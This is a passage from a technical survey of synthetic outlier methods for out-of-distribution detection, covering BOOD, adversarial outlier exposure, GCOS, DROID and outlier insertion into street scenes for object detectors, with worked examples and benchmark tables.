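When BOOD pushes the features of a dog across the decision boundary into "cat", the result could be an ordinary cat rather than an outlier. Which one it is depends on how much empty space lies between the two classes, because the boundary marks only where their logits are equal.

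Suppose the features of two classes lie on a line, each class has a standard deviation of 1, and their averages are 10 apart. A point that has just crossed the boundary from the first class to the second is 5.1 from the first average and 4.9 from the second. Hardly any member of either class is that far from its average, so the point is an outlier. If it moves another 3.5 toward the second average, it is only 1.4 away, which is ordinary for a member of that class.

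If the two class averages are only 3 apart, a point just across the boundary is 1.6 from one and 1.4 from the other. It could belong to either class, and there is no room between them for an outlier. This case is especially likely with BOOD, because images that change class after very few steps often come from overlapping classes.

However, the features have 768 dimensions, and the gradient steps need not lead straight towards the other class. If the same point also moved 4 standard deviations in a direction where both classes average zero, its distance from the second average would be √(1.4² + 4²) = 4.2, making it an outlier even though the classes overlap.

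BOOD therefore does not guarantee that its pictures are outliers. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that a large c can push features into the region of another known class and that a small c may leave them too close to their starting point. In their examples, the pictures gradually turn into another class or into something that fits none. They also point out that the classifier may be wrong about unfamiliar features, so BOOD can misjudge when a feature has crossed the boundary. The good results on CIFAR-100 suggest that enough of the pictures are outliers, but do not show how many.

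Adversarial training also uses gradient steps to move an image across a decision boundary, but it keeps the original label. A pixel perturbation of 8/255 changes the classifier's prediction while the picture still shows a dog, so "dog" remains the right label. BOOD instead changes the input that guides the diffusion model in generating a new picture, which may no longer show a dog.

The distinction depends on the diffusion model responding to the change in the features. If the steps exploited a weakness of the classifier alone, the diffusion model could still draw an ordinary dog, and BOOD would label it an outlier. This seems not to be the usual outcome, since pictures generated from moved features were useful in the ablations, while using unmoved features gave very bad results.

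### Lowering the energy of synthetic outliers

A gradient step can also make an existing outlier harder to reject. Botschen and colleagues developed adversarial outlier exposure (AOE), which perturbs each training outlier x with a single step down the classifier's energy:

x̂ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ E(x))

The classifier then trains on x̂ with the usual outlier exposure penalty. In 2018, ACET perturbed noise in a similar way, but with 40 steps that raised confidence instead of one step that lowers energy.

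Suppose a two-class classifier gives an outlier the logits (1, 0). The outlier's energy is −log(e¹ + e⁰) = −1.31, and the classifier's confidence is 73%. If the step changes the logits to (4, 0), the energy falls to −4.02 and the confidence rises to 98%. The penalty, which is at least 0.69, rises from 0.81 to 2.02, so the classifier has much more to correct.

The step can lower the energy without changing the penalty, because the penalty does not depend on the overall level of the logits. If the step changed the logits to (4, 3), the energy would fall even further, to −4.31, but the confidence and the penalty would stay the same. Training would then put no extra pressure on the network to raise the energy again.

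Botschen and colleagues took classifiers already trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and trained each for ten more epochs with about 10,000 outliers from BigGAN, a generative network trained only on the ID images. To get outliers, they fed BigGAN random numbers with a larger variance than usual. The perturbation size ε was 0.5, far larger than the usual 8/255.

The next table uses energy as the detection score and averages over eight sets of test outliers. In the third row, random Gaussian noise replaces the gradient step.

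| Training | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | AUROC | FPR95 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 94.6% | 86.9% | 43.7% | 75.5% | 81.8% | 47.5% |
| Outliers, unperturbed | 94.5% | 93.8% | 28.9% | 75.5% | 84.4% | 42.4% |
| Outliers with random noise | 94.5% | 96.6% | 16.3% | 75.0% | 91.1% | 31.2% |
| AOE | 94.4% | 96.8% | 16.0% | 74.8% | 93.7% | 24.7% |

AOE clearly outperformed training with unperturbed outliers, with little loss of accuracy. But random noise did almost as well on CIFAR-10 and gave about 70% of AOE's gain in AUROC on CIFAR-100. The noise was slightly stronger than the gradient step, with a standard deviation of 0.71 per value against a fixed change of 0.5. Two of the eight test sets were pure noise, where training with noisy outliers may have an advantage.

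The Mahalanobis detector, a post-hoc method that needs no training on outliers, came close to AOE on CIFAR-10, with an FPR95 of 17.0%. It did worse on CIFAR-100, at 36.3%.

The random-noise results for AOE and BOOD differ from those for attacked outliers, where ACET's worst-case search usually worked far better than training on plain noise. Clean outliers do not tend to lie in the most damaging direction, so random changes may be nearly as useful for training a classifier to handle them.

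This may also be why training with stronger perturbations, made with PGD instead of a single step, consistently gave worse detection. Botschen and colleagues also tried perturbing the ID images to raise their energy while training the classifier to keep it low. This made detection much worse, in line with earlier findings on adversarial training, so AOE perturbs only outliers.

AOE's robustness to attack remains uncertain. Under FGSM attacks of increasing size, its AUROC stayed above chance, whereas ordinary outlier exposure fell below chance on some test sets. Botschen and colleagues used no multi-step attack such as PGD, which can defeat networks trained only on FGSM examples. The attack also raised softmax confidence, but the detector used energy, so an attacker who lowered the energy directly could do more damage.

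### Between the classes or beyond them

BOOD places outliers between known classes. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* recommends almost the opposite. Its method, GCOS, looks for directions in which the features of ID images hardly vary, and moves along them:

1. Set aside some ID images for calibration. At the start of each epoch, compute their Mahalanobis distances to the class average, and record the 95th and 99th percentiles.
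2. Find the main directions of variation, which together explain 90% of the variance. The remaining directions are the candidates.
3. Start at a class average μ and move along a candidate direction v, which gives the outlier μ + αv. Search for the two values of α at which the distance equals the recorded percentiles.
4. Choose α at random between those two values.

Vernekar and colleagues used a similar idea in 2019, moving away from the surface of plausible images at right angles. The percentiles add an automatic way to set the distance, so that the outliers are neither too easy nor impossible to tell from real features.

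GCOS outliers differ from VOS outliers mainly in direction. With 128 Gaussian features, the two percentiles correspond to distances of about 12.5 and 13, slightly less than the 14 for VOS. A VOS outlier spreads that distance over all 128 directions, so it is a little unusual in each. A GCOS outlier that moves along a single direction is 12.5 to 13 standard deviations from the mean in that direction and at the mean in all others.

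In a two-dimensional picture of the features, VOS outliers surrounded each class, including the side facing its neighbour. GCOS outliers clustered on the far sides of neighbouring classes, where an ordinary classifier is confident because no other class is near.

*Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* tests the method on four tasks with outliers from the same field as the ID data. They are digits in unfamiliar colours, unfamiliar dog breeds, damaged industrial products, and eye diseases other than the one the classifier grades. NCIS is an extension of Dream-OOD with a more flexible model of each class. The table gives FPR95:

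| Method | Coloured digits | Dog breeds | Damaged products | Eye diseases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 32.5% | 80.0% | 27.7% | 81.5% |
| VOS | 18.5% | 5.0% | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Dream-OOD | 25.5% | 80.0% | 27.7% | 89.0% |
| NCIS | 24.5% | 10.0% | 3.1% | 85.5% |
| GCOS, main result | 1.0% | 0.0% | 23.1% | 73.0% |
| GCOS, average of five runs | 23.5% | 24.0% | 3.1% | 80.0% |

GCOS's mean AUROC is 93.5% in the main results but 91.4% when averaged over five runs, slightly below the 92.0% for NCIS. The five-run averages are much worse than the main results on three of the four tasks. A fair ranking would need repeated runs of every method. The dog task has only 100 ID test images, so about five images determine the threshold.

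In two of these tasks the outliers keep their semantic class (a digit in a new colour, a scratched screw), so the tasks do not test OOD detection in the usual semantic sense. On the standard near-OOD test for CIFAR-10, which uses CIFAR-100 images as the outliers, GCOS did worse than training with outliers drawn from Gaussians as in VOS, with an FPR95 of 72.5% compared with 49.0%. On ImageNet-100 the two methods were almost equal, with average AUROCs of 94.3% and 94.1%.

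The case for avoiding the space between classes is therefore weak, and so is the case for preferring it. *DROID* (2025), which deals with text, makes outliers by mixing the features of two known classes. The system sorts users' requests by purpose and has to reject those that fit none of its categories. It draws a random number θ between 0 and 1 and forms

outlier = θ · (features from one class) + (1 − θ) · (features from another)

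One in five of these points lies no more than a tenth of the way from one original to the other, so some are nearly identical to real requests. DROID worked most reliably when about half of its training outliers were of this kind and half were real sentences from other domains. With images, blending objects was harmful in the VOS experiments, while mixing class names in Dream-OOD produced many in-distribution pictures but still gave a fairly good detector. Whether the region between two classes is empty seems to depend on the data and the feature space.

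### Labels and boxes in street scenes

*Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues, 2026) examines which properties of synthetic outliers matter most in practice. An object detector for driving can miss an unfamiliar object entirely, because it is trained to treat everything unlabelled as background. VOS does not solve this, since it only scores boxes the detector has already drawn.

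Their method puts the outliers into the scenes themselves:

1. ChatGPT lists 90 objects that would be unusual in a street, such as a penguin or a sofa.
2. Stable Diffusion paints one of them over a known object or onto an empty patch of road.
3. A second detector, Grounding DINO, which finds objects named in a text prompt, checks the result. It draws a tight box around the new object. If it finds the original object instead, the method restores the original picture and label, and if it finds nothing, the method discards the box.
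4. The main detector trains on the altered scenes, with all outliers in one extra class.

The training set had 10,702 scenes with 15,604 outliers. On real photographs of road obstacles, the trained detector found 85.2% of the unfamiliar objects. VOS found 2.9%, and an ordinary detector found 25.5% when every box it drew counted as a detection. The extra class worked well here, although it had done worse than an energy loss in the VOS experiments. One likely reason is that training with the extra class teaches the detector to draw boxes around unfamiliar objects at all.

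The number of outliers mattered less than expected. The next table gives average precision, which measures how well a detector finds objects, avoids false alarms and draws accurate boxes. The last column is for the known classes.

| Share of outliers kept | Road obstacles | Unusual scenes from the web | Lost cargo | Known classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0% | 2.4% | 5.2% | 40.4% |
| A quarter | 46.4% | 26.1% | 29.9% | 40.0% |
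| All | 48.7% | 26.0% | 32.2% | 38.7% |

Using a quarter of the outliers gave most of the benefit and barely reduced performance on the known classes. Using all of them reduced performance mainly on rare classes whose members the outliers had replaced, such as bicycles and trailers.

The outliers did not have to match the test objects closely either. Twenty of the 90 kinds also appeared in the test photographs, and removing them lowered the same detector's scores by at most 1.5 points. Removing 20 unrelated kinds lowered the scores by up to 0.5 points. For a version based on Grounding DINO, removing the unrelated kinds lowered the score on lost cargo by 4.1 points, compared with 3.6 for the kinds in the test photographs, so variety itself seems to help.

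Accurate labels mattered far more. When Sadia Ilyas and colleagues kept the original boxes instead of using tight ones, average precision on road obstacles fell from 46.9% to 1.3%. Leaving some outliers in the scenes unlabeled lowered the score on unusual scenes from 26.0% to 20.0%.

The diffusion model was supposed to replace 9,952 cars, but 1,307 of the results were still cars. Without the check, these would have entered the training set as outliers. Restoring them raised average precision for cars from 51.0% to 54.7%. Dream-OOD and BOOD each train on 100,000 generated pictures without a comparable check on what the pictures show.
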